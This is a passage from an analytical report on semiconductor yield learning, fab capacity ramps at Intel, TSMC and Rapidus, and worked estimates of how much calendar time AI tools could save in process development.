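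In the early 1990s, a programme at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Robert Leachman and David Hodges, began benchmarking chip factories in several countries on measures such as cycle time and defect density. Such comparisons can link shorter cycle times with better yield, but they can't easily show that one caused the other, because a well-run factory is likely to be good at both. Two economists linked to the programme, Nile Hatch and David Mowery, concluded in 1998 that yields rose because engineers deliberately worked on them, not automatically as factories made more wafers. They also found that introducing a new process slowed the improvement of existing ones by drawing engineers away. A shorter cycle time is therefore of little use if engineers are too busy to study the results.

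Leachman also worked with Samsung, which cut the time to make its memory chips from more than 80 days to under 30 between 1996 and 1999, mainly through better scheduling. If each learning cycle also takes 24.5 days for masks, analysis and decisions, that change would raise the number of cycles from about 3.5 a year to 6.7. Today's logic flows are much longer than the memory flows of the 1990s, so 30 days is not a realistic expectation for them, but the case shows that a factory can greatly shorten its production time without leaving its machines idle.

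### Dividing wafers between experiments and customers

Each experimental wafer takes machine time from one the factory could sell. A factory that makes 15,000 wafers a month might set aside 5% of them, or 750, for experiments. If a month of experiments raises yield from 70% to 71%, the other 14,250 wafers produce extra good chips each month equal to the output of about 200 wafers at the old yield. At that rate, the extra chips make up for the 750 experimental wafers in just under four months.

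Experiments are easier to justify early in a ramp, when a single fix may raise yield by several points and many months of production remain. Later, each extra point takes more work and applies to less remaining production. Managers also need to know whether the factory could have sold the test wafers. When demand exceeds supply, as Intel said it did for its processors throughout the first half of 2026, every test wafer displaces one that could have been sold.

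A factory can lower the cost of experiments by running them on product wafers. If engineers slightly change one etch time on half the wafers in a customer's lot and stay within the qualified range, most of the chips will still work and the factory can sell them. Riskier changes need test wafers.

### Installing machines and raising wafer starts

The output of a factory depends on its scarcest type of machine. If it has enough deposition chambers and scanners for 10,000 wafers a month but only enough of one inspection tool for 6,000, it can make only 6,000. Companies therefore plan a capacity ramp machine by machine, in roughly this order:

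1. Builders finish the cleanroom and its supplies of power, gas, water and exhaust.
2. Installers move in each machine and connect it, and the supplier shows that it meets its specification.
3. Process engineers run test wafers and adjust each chamber until its results match those of a reference chamber.
4. Once the factory has at least one of every machine, it runs full-flow lots to find out whether the transferred process works there.
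5. New technicians and engineers train alongside people who already run the process.
6. The factory adds second and third machines at each step and raises wafer starts in stages, checking yield and queues before each increase.

Completing a thin line, with one machine for each step, before duplicating any machine gives the yield team its first finished wafers months earlier. However, a breakdown at any step stops the whole line because no second machine can take over.

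McKinsey's *Ramping up at warp speed*, written in the mid-2010s, describes how such plans go wrong. A ramp involves thousands of machines, and responsibility for each one passes between construction crews, equipment engineers and process engineers. Plans often leave out how a handover should work. Factories may also not record how long similar installations took, so nobody notices early that one is running late. McKinsey recommends naming one owner for each family of machines, meeting briefly every day, reviewing the whole ramp every week, and recording progress in one shared system.

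Changes to the process also disrupt the capacity ramp. McKinsey points out that switching to a different corrosive etching gas can require new chemical cabinets, more construction and different tests. A yield team that adopts a better gas halfway through installation may therefore delay the factory even though the new gas improves the process.

McKinsey estimates that better planning and tracking could shorten a ramp by 20%, or about three and a half months of an 18-month ramp. The firm sells advice on the subject and does not publish the data behind this estimate. It also estimates that each week of delay costs a high-volume leading-edge factory tens of millions of dollars in revenue.

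### Copying the process exactly

A process that works in one factory can fail in another because of a difference nobody thought important, such as the length of a gas pipe or the order in which a technician cleans a chamber. Intel responded with a policy called "Copy Exactly!", which doesn't require engineers to know which details matter. The receiving factory reproduces everything that might affect the process, including machine models, settings, chemicals, suppliers and maintenance procedures, unless copying is impossible or a change has an overwhelming advantage.

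They then check the match in stages, comparing first the machines' settings and incoming materials, then films and etched features on test wafers, then transistor measurements, and finally the yield of whole chips. This order lets them find a mismatch in a deposition chamber within days, before it can spoil a full-flow lot months later.

Exact copying also makes it easier to find out why yields differ between factories. If the original factory yields 65% and the new one 55%, engineers can run some lots through the first 40 layers in one factory and finish them in the other. If the wafers that start in the new factory do badly wherever they finish, the fault lies in the first 40 layers. Engineers can then change the layer at which lots switch factories to narrow the search. The method works only if both factories use the same flow, and each transfer adds handling and shipping time.

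Hatch and Mowery found that factories introduced new processes more successfully when the development and production lines had the same equipment and were close together. They also found that some of what engineers had learned at the original site did not carry over when a process was transferred.

The copying policy slows improvement. When one of three factories running the same flow develops a better recipe, it must be approved and tested for all three, and until then the other two keep losing chips. Copying also reproduces the original's weaknesses. A development line built for flexibility may use machines that are too slow for volume production, and if the company replaces them during the transfer, it has to match the new machines from scratch.

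### Intel 18A, from Oregon to Arizona

Intel developed 18A in Oregon and had begun risk production by April 2025. In October 2025, Intel said that Fab 52, its new factory in Arizona, was fully operational and would reach high-volume production later that year. An outside roadmap puts the start of mass production in November, but on the Oregon development lines rather than in Arizona. Tan and Zinsner reported that both states were producing wafers by January 2026, but did not say how many came from each.

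| Date | What Intel said about 18A yield | What Intel or others said about output |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | In line with internal plans, but below what Tan wanted | Wafers coming from Oregon and Arizona |
| April 2026 | Ahead of internal projections | Still early in the ramp |
| July 2026 | Ahead of expectations | About 25% above target and up more than 50% on the previous quarter |
| July 2026 (outside report) | Wafer-to-wafer problem fixed | Up to 15,000 wafers a month |
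| November 2026 | 70%, with no stated measure | No new figure |

The figure of 15,000 comes from an outside account relayed by Shilov, whose headline puts the output "at both sites", so it could be the total or the figure for each site. The 50% growth figure is more useful because Intel published it. Tan and Zinsner attributed the higher output of Intel's recent nodes to better yields, shorter cycle times and more wafer starts, but did not say how much each contributed.

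Intel has not published its internal yield targets, so statements that compare yields with them are hard to interpret. A yield can be ahead of plan because it is high or because the plan was modest. Tan said in January that yields matched the plan but were still too low, which suggests that the plan for late 2025 was modest.

The 70% figure is the first from Tan himself, and it conflicts with a market rumour that TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed in July, that yield had already risen to 85%. Under the Poisson formula, a chip that yields 70% averages more than twice as many killer defects as one that yields 85%. Both figures could be right if the rumour concerned a chip less than half the size, or if it counted chips that Intel could sell only with some parts switched off. Otherwise, the chief executive's later and lower figure is safer to plan with.

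中财网's *英特尔18A良率提升成本下降 获微软订单股价反弹* (2026) also reports a "double-digit" yield improvement in the third quarter. If this means ten percentage points, from 60% to 70%, the average number of killer defects per chip fell by 30%. If it means a relative gain of 11%, from 63% to 70%, the number fell by 23%. One quarter leaves time for about one full-flow cycle, so either reduction would be faster than 15% per cycle. But the article does not give the starting yield, and the quarter may have ended below 70%.

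Costs have fallen quickly as well. In July, Tan and Zinsner put the cost of the main version of Panther Lake about 50% below its level at the start of the year, and in October Hsiao reported a 40% cut in the costs of 18A. The two figures probably have different starting points or cover different things. Yield can't be calculated from either figure alone, because the cost of a good chip is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of good chips on it. That cost could halve because yield doubled from 35% to 70%, or because yield rose from 50% to 70% while each wafer became 30% cheaper. Wafers get cheaper when a factory spreads its fixed costs over more of them.

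The early ramp was still expensive. Intel's foundry business lost $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, more than in the previous quarter, and Zinsner blamed the increase on the start of 18A. The loss then shrank in each of the next three quarters, to $2.4 billion, $2.1 billion and $1.9 billion. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) gives foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 58% from a year earlier, but revenue is a poor measure of the ramp because it covers every node and comes mostly from sales to Intel's own product groups.

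On 18 November 2026 Tan announced the first outside customer for 18A. Intel's technology chief later said the customer had chosen 18A-P, the version that entered risk production in June (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The customer's name and order volume are not public. Its chips will share much of the 18A flow, so they should benefit from what Intel learned on Panther Lake, but they still need their own design, qualification and ramp.

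### TSMC's five 2-nanometre factories

TSMC planned to ramp five 2-nanometre (N2) factories during 2026. N2 had entered volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025, so the five presumably include several buildings at each site. Ramping them together increases output faster than filling one factory after another, but TSMC has to match thousands of chambers and spread its experienced engineers over more buildings. A defect that all five share will ruin more wafers before anyone finds it.

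N2's share of wafer revenue, the latest evidence of its output, rose from 3% in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third. This suggests that shipments more than doubled in three months, unless prices changed sharply. N2's share of revenue is higher than its share of wafers because wafers on new nodes cost more. If an N2 wafer sells for three times the average price of the others, 8% of revenue is less than 3% of wafers.

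Sales also lag behind wafer starts. Wafers sold in the third quarter probably entered production around the spring, before the later buildings could have contributed much, so revenue in early 2027 will be a better test of the five-factory plan. Intel described a similar lag when it began shifting wafers to server processors in the third quarter of 2025. Tan and Zinsner didn't expect those wafers to leave the factory until around late March 2026.

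### Where AI shortens the ramp

A failure-analysis agent is a language-model program that can search a factory's records and use its analysis software. It could suggest where to cut a failed chip, find the machines that all the bad wafers went through, and revise its explanation of the failure when the microscope image arrives. Engineers already do all of this, but the records may be spread over many databases, which an agent can search at any hour.

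In a flow with 1,000 steps and five chambers per step, the search covers 5,000 possible causes. If the software flags every chamber whose wafers look worse by a margin that chance alone would produce 1% of the time, it will flag about 50 chambers that have nothing wrong with them. A useful agent therefore has to combine the statistics with knowledge of what each step can do, and someone has to confirm the suspected cause with a cross-section or a split lot.

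The physical work limits how much time software can save. Suppose a diagnosis takes ten days: three to search the data, five to prepare and image samples, and two for review. Software that cut the search and review time by 80% would shorten the diagnosis to six days. For a fault that arises suddenly, those four days matter more to output than to the learning rate. A faulty chamber that processes 100 wafers a day would damage 400 fewer wafers.

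Intel has said little publicly that could be used to test this. Tan and Zinsner said in July that the company was adopting an "AI-first" approach throughout its operations and expected a collaboration with Google Cloud to speed up the change. They didn't say how much AI had contributed to yield or cycle time, and the improvement on 18A had begun before that announcement.

Faster diagnosis cannot make up for a shortage of machines. In January, Zinsner said that Intel's capital spending in 2026 would support demand in 2027 and beyond. By April, Tan and Zinsner were directing most of that spending to equipment that directly raises wafer output. Some of it would do so within the year, which is possible only where a cleanroom already has space. In July, Intel raised its spending plan to more than $20 billion, hurried to place orders with toolmakers and sped up cleanroom construction. It has since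 been installing production machines at its next Arizona factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

In an invented case, a machine takes 12 months to arrive, two to install and one to match. AI that halved the matching time would save two weeks out of 15 months. It could save more by predicting a year ahead which type of machine will run short, so the company can order it in time.

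Higher yield can also reduce the number of machines a company has to wait for. Suppose a company plans to meet its target for good chips by processing 10,000 wafers a month at 70% yield, and the last machines it needs for this arrive in month 18. If yield reaches 78% by month 16, the company needs only about 9,000 wafers a month, and it meets its target two months early if the machines already installed can process that many. If they can process only 8,000, it still has to wait for the next delivery.

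## Estimating how much calendar time AI could save

A planner can't simply add up the savings from the separate stages, because some stages overlap and others are not on the critical path. One calculation for the whole programme avoids counting the same days twice:

total time = sum over stages of (dependent cycles × time per cycle) + fixed waits

A learning cycle is dependent if it cannot start until the team understands the previous cycle's result, so wafer lots that run side by side count as one cycle. Fixed waits, such as stress tests and machine installation, take the same time however many cycles came before them.

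To use the formula, a planner can follow these steps:

1. List the stages on the critical path, and count only the days on which each one holds up the end date. If a six-month reliability test overlaps with four months of unfinished yield work, count two months.
2. Count the dependent cycles in each stage, from lot records where they exist.
3. Split a typical cycle into physical work, analysis and decisions. Note how much of the analysis consists of probing wafers or preparing samples, which software cannot do.
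4. Label every input as measured (from the company's own logs), reported (published for a comparable programme) or assumed.
5. Change one input at a time, and check after each change whether another chain of tasks has become the longest.

### A programme of 12 cycles

| Input | Value | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent full-flow cycles | 12 | Assumed | Foundries rarely disclose the number |
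| Physical work per cycle | 105 days | Assumed | 9 days for masks and 96 in the factory, close to reported figures |
| Analysis and decisions per cycle | 15 days | Assumed | The earlier example of one cycle |
| Tests and installation | 180 days | Assumed | Includes a 1,000-hour stress test, a reported 42 days |

The total is 12 × 120 + 180 = 1,620 days, or almost four and a half years. None of the inputs is measured. A planner inside a chipmaker can make a better estimate, starting with the number of cycles, because an error of one cycle changes the total by 120 days.

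| Change | Calculation | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 × 120 + 180 | 1,620 days | – |
| Instant analysis and decisions | 12 × 105 + 180 | 1,440 days | 11% |
| Eight cycles instead of 12 | 8 × 120 + 180 | 1,140 days | 30% |
| Eight cycles, with instant analysis and decisions | 8 × 105 + 180 | 1,020 days | 37% |
| Physical work takes half as long | 12 × 67.5 + 180 | 990 days | 39% |

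Making analysis and decisions instant saves 180 days over the whole programme. Avoiding just two of the 12 cycles saves 240.

Instant analysis and decisions would require software to interpret the results as soon as the last test ended and managers to approve the next lot immediately. If probing and sample preparation take six of the 15 days, software can remove only nine, and the saving falls from 180 days to 108, or 7%.

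To finish in eight cycles instead of 12, the team has to learn one and a half times as much from each. For example, if each cycle removes 15% of the remaining defects, 12 cycles remove 86% of them. To remove as many in eight cycles, each cycle must remove 22%. AI could help by ranking the causes of failure more accurately, or by warning that a planned experiment will probably fail.

Halving the time spent on physical work would depend mainly on shortening waits in the factory, and faster analysis would help little. If masks still take nine days, the time in the factory must fall from 96 days to 43.5. With 32 days of raw process time, as in the earlier example, each lot could wait only 11.5 days instead of 64. In the simple queueing model with two machines at each step, the machines could then be busy only about half the time. AI scheduling might achieve part of the reduction, but most of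 it would probably require spare machines.

Rapidus's single-wafer approach is another way to shorten the physical work. In the simulation that Ishimaru cites, cycle time falls by 40% with lots of 25 wafers and by 60% with lots of 13. Applying those cuts to the 96 days in the factory gives programmes of 1,159 and 929 days. A third of the larger reduction comes from using smaller lots, which a conventional factory could also try.

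### How the result changes with the inputs

| Programme | Total | Saving from instant analysis and decisions | Saving from a third fewer cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,620 days | 11% | 30% |
| Analysis and decisions take 45 days per cycle | 1,980 days | 27% | 30% |
| Physical work takes 60 days per cycle | 1,080 days | 17% | 28% |
| Six cycles | 900 days | 10% | 27% |
| Fixed waits of 540 days | 1,980 days | 9% | 24% |
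| 15 dependent short loops of 29 days come first | 2,055 days | 20% | 30% |

Running a third fewer cycles saves between 24% and 30% of the calendar time in every row. The saving from instant analysis and decisions varies much more, and is largest for a company that takes 45 days over them. But such a company could probably recover many of those days without AI, by giving engineers more authority to start lots.

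The last row adds an early stage of short loops, each with 14 days of physical work and 15 days of analysis and decisions. This stage takes up about a fifth of the programme but accounts for more than half of the time saved by making analysis and decisions instant (225 of 405 days).

### Why the saving could be large

Companies that sell AI for process development argue that it helps engineers find a good recipe with fewer wafers. In Semiconductor Engineering's *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs*, Meghali Chopra, chief executive of Sandbox Semiconductor, describes a method that starts with 10 to 50 wafer runs. Software uses the measurements to calibrate a physical model of the etch, and engineers then use the model to search for a recipe in simulation. The physics prevents absurd predictions, such as a negative width, that a purely statistical model can make with so little data.

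According to the article, this made developing some etch processes for 3D logic and memory chips up to eight times faster. If every short loop in the longer programme sped up eightfold, the early stage would shrink from 435 days to 54, and the whole programme would be 19% shorter.

Regina Freed of Applied Materials says in the same article that the company's AIx software is designed to double the speed of process research and widen process windows by 30%. The wider windows could save more time than the faster research, because a recipe that tolerates more drift is less likely to fail during integration, where each extra full-flow cycle adds 120 days.

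Simulation can also rule out experiments before anyone starts a wafer. At an NVIDIA event in Seoul in November 2026, Kim Jung-hwan of the memory maker SK hynix described an AI model that predicts how an etch changes the shape of a structure. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI*, reported that the company could use the model to make fewer real test chips. Kim said the company's production etches have at least five stages. Ten candidate settings for each of five stages would give 100,000 combinations, far more than a factory could test.

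Samsung reported a larger speed-up at the same event. According to *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"* (박, 2026), the company cut a simulation of heat and deformation from about a day to a minute or less. Its software divides a chip into small regions, uses AI to predict each region's temperature and deformation, and combines the results. 박 expects this to shorten product development but gives no example of a product that was ready sooner.

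Optical correction of mask patterns has the best evidence from real wafers. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) reports a 57-fold speed-up from cuLitho, NVIDIA's software for this work. An AI model that predicts a nearly finished mask halved the number of iterations. In 1.5 million measurements on silicon, the depth of focus (how far the wafer's surface can be from perfect focus and still print correctly) rose from 59 to 80 nanometres.

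If the correction takes three days per mask set, almost eliminating it would save at most 36 days over 12 cycles. But the improved focus might save a whole cycle by preventing a failed pattern.

AI could also reduce the number of lots that parallel experiments require. In the earlier calculation, preparing for every possible outcome of four successive experiments took 40 lots. The team would need far fewer if a model could predict the most likely outcome. Suppose the team groups its 12 cycles into six pairs, and runs the first experiment of each pair alongside the follow-up that the model predicts will be needed. If the model is right half the time, three pairs take one cycle each and the other three take two. The programme then needs nine cycles instead of 12 and finishes in 1,260 days. It uses 15 lots instead of 12, because each wrong prediction wastes one lot.

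Rapidus wants to combine AI with a faster factory. In July 2025, it argued that processing wafers one at a time produces more data for training the AI models that will help raise yield (Rapidus, 2025). If the factory spent 50 days on each lot, as the company promises, and masks took another ten, a programme of eight cycles with instant analysis and decisions would take 8 × 60 + 180 = 660 days. This is 59% shorter than the original 1,620 days, but it requires all these improvements to work at once.

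### Why the saving could be small

The same companies also give some reasons for doubt. Kim said that SK hynix brings in new machines and materials with each year's products, which leaves too little time to make a model accurate. Experiments at the research stage also produce little data. To compensate, SK hynix trains an AI model on a small data set until it matches the simulation, then uses it to generate more data. This gives engineers many more predictions, but all of them will omit any interaction that the original simulation left out.

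Models trained on simulated devices can find defects in real ones even when the simulations leave out some physics. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) reviews work in which researchers got such models to work on experimental measurements by adding noise to the data, among other techniques. This is encouraging for diagnosis, where the defect already exists and engineers have measured its effects. It is harder to predict how two new modules will interact before anyone has combined them.

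Rapidus may have run into this problem with its SRAM. Its fast line soon produced working transistors, but combining them into memory cells appears to be much harder (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*).

Rare faults also limit prediction because the necessary data do not exist until the factory is running at volume. Semiconductor Engineering notes that ramping a process often exposes new sources of variation. Anjaneya Thakar of the design-software company Synopsys says there that data from 5,000 wafers, and then from 500,000, could vastly improve a yield model built from one lot of 25. A development line running 500 wafers a month needs ten months to produce 5,000.

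The article also includes a case from PDF Solutions, which sells data-analysis software to factories. A customer's yield had dropped, and engineers had narrowed the cause to ten process steps, but each machine had thousands of sensors. AI identified one etcher that needed cleaning unusually often. Engineers then found that someone had fitted a seal wrongly during maintenance, letting gas leak into the chamber. The software probably saved days of searching, but no simulation of the process could have predicted that mistake.

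Faster learning does not shorten the stress tests or make a scarce machine arrive sooner. These fixed waits total 180 days, which is 11% of the original programme but 27% of the 660-day one, so further improvements to the cycles save less and less time.

If AI shortens the longest chain of tasks, another chain, such as building the factory, may become the longest. Converge Digest reports that Rapidus broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and made its first exposures in April 2025. Its first lot followed in June, 21 months after construction began. That was quick, but the factory was still far from volume production.

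Suppose a factory takes 1,300 days to build, equip and staff, and work on it starts on the same day as process development. Shortening process development from 1,620 days to 1,140 then brings production forward by only 320 days, and shortening it to 660 brings no further gain. The company could start construction earlier, but it would have to order machines before it knew exactly what the process needed.

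At Rapidus, customers' designs have already become a bottleneck. The company confirmed a delay to some of its advanced chips, which a spokesperson attributed to potential customers demanding more because of rapid progress in AI, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Faisal reports that the standard design kit may arrive as early as the start of 2027, but the high-performance kit may not arrive until around 2028.

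In a more cautious estimate, AI removes nine days of analysis and decision-making from each cycle and avoids one of the 12 cycles. The programme then takes 11 × 111 + 180 = 1,401 days, a saving of 14%. This is more plausible for a node started today than the 59% in the optimistic case, because it does not depend on a faster factory or on accurate predictions of how new modules will interact. But the estimate is sensitive to the number of cycles avoided. Avoiding two more would raise the saving to 27%.

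### SMART USA's 35% target

The US government once funded an institute, SMART USA, to shorten development with digital twins, which are virtual models of chips, machines or whole factories. In January 2025 NIST announced a $285 million award to the Semiconductor Research Corporation for the institute, as part of a planned total investment of more than $1 billion. One of its aims was to cut development cycle times by 35% within five years. In *Semiconductor R&D Programs*, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, argued for the institute on the grounds that digital twins could optimise a process "without the time and expense of physical trials".

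Two months before the award, the U.S. Department of Commerce had given the target as 30%. Neither announcement stated how long a development cycle took at the time, so the target had no published baseline.

The stage was also unclear. NIST applied the target to semiconductor manufacturing, advanced packaging, assembly and test. In October 2025 the institute's operations manager, Dean (2025), in *Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Research with Twins Manufacturing USA Institute*, described it as a cut in "process development cycle time". The effect on a node depends greatly on the interpretation:

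| What becomes 35% shorter | Effect on the example programme |
|---|---|
| The early stage of short loops only | 2,055 days become 1,903, a saving of 7% |
| Every full-flow cycle | 1,620 days become 1,116, a saving of 31% |
| The whole programme, including fixed waits | 1,620 days become 1,053, a saving of 35% |

Shortening each full-flow cycle by 35% would save 42 days per cycle. Analysis and decisions take only 15 days, so at least 27 days would have to come from mask making or the factory. The whole programme could also be shortened by 35% if it took eight cycles of about 109 days each.

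The SMART USA Institute never produced a measured result. Dean's slides set out a plan that ran to December 2029 and still listed a method for quantifying the value of digital tools as something to establish. In its first call for projects, the institute expected the selected teams to start on 1 January 2026. On 10 December 2025 it learned that the government had cancelled its funding "for convenience", according to Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled* (2025).

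A spokesperson said the government had told the institute it had met all its performance targets. Those were presumably administrative milestones, since the first projects were still three weeks from starting. Lofgren and Stevens (2025), senior Democrats on the House science committee, called the decision arbitrary and asked NIST to justify it. They wrote that the institute had attracted more than 100 partners and that the administration had cited a new focus on leadership in critical and emerging technologies. The cancellation leaves the 35% target untested.

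### Other claims, by baseline, stage and result

The same checks work for any published speed-up.

| Claim | Baseline | Stage | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials' EPIC Center: six years instead of 10 to 12 | The usual path, with no defined starting point | Concept to commercial use | None yet |
| Applied Materials' AIx: twice as fast | Not stated | Process research | None given |
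| Sandbox: up to eight times as fast | Not stated | Some etch recipes | Given without dates or wafer counts |
| Lam: half the cost | The best engineer in its contest | One simulated etch | Cost, not days |
| Samsung: up to 4,000 times as fast | About a day on conventional processors | Heat and deformation simulation | Computing time |
| SK hynix: over 30 times as fast | A processor running 32 threads | Heat and deformation simulation | Computing time |
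| cuLitho: 57 times as fast | Conventional methods | Optical correction | Computing time, plus better printing on wafers |
| Rapidus: 50 days instead of 120 | A typical factory | Wafer processing | One early lot in a nearly empty factory |

SK hynix's figure comes from dividing the calculation among graphics processors, not from the AI etch model. The claims with the clearest baselines also cover the narrowest tasks. None of the companies traced the time saved in its own stage through to the date a node entered production.

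### Evidence from whole nodes in 2026

As of early December 2026, no chipmaker appears to have publicly credited AI with finishing a whole node or pilot line early. TSMC's A14 is the nearest candidate. In July, Shilov judged that A14 was maturing considerably faster than N2 had, and suggested that production might start ahead of schedule if customers' designs were ready. But Shilov attributed the progress at least partly to TSMC's experience with nanosheets, and did not mention AI as a cause.

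A14's lead is also less clear in transistor performance than in SRAM yield. Its test chip reached close to 90% of target performance in July 2026, up from more than 85% in April. N2 had passed 90% by April 2024, 18 to 20 months before its volume production. If A14 enters production in January 2028, it will have reached a similar level about as long before production as N2 did. If it starts in the second half of 2028, as Shilov expects, that lead time will be at least four months longer than N2's.

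TSMC could make the comparison more informative by publishing the number of dependent cycles and their average length for both nodes. Even then, the effect of better software would be hard to separate from the effect of engineers' experience with nanosheets. A chipmaker could test AI more directly within one node by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen module teams and counting the wafers and days that every team, with or without the tool, needs to meet its specification.
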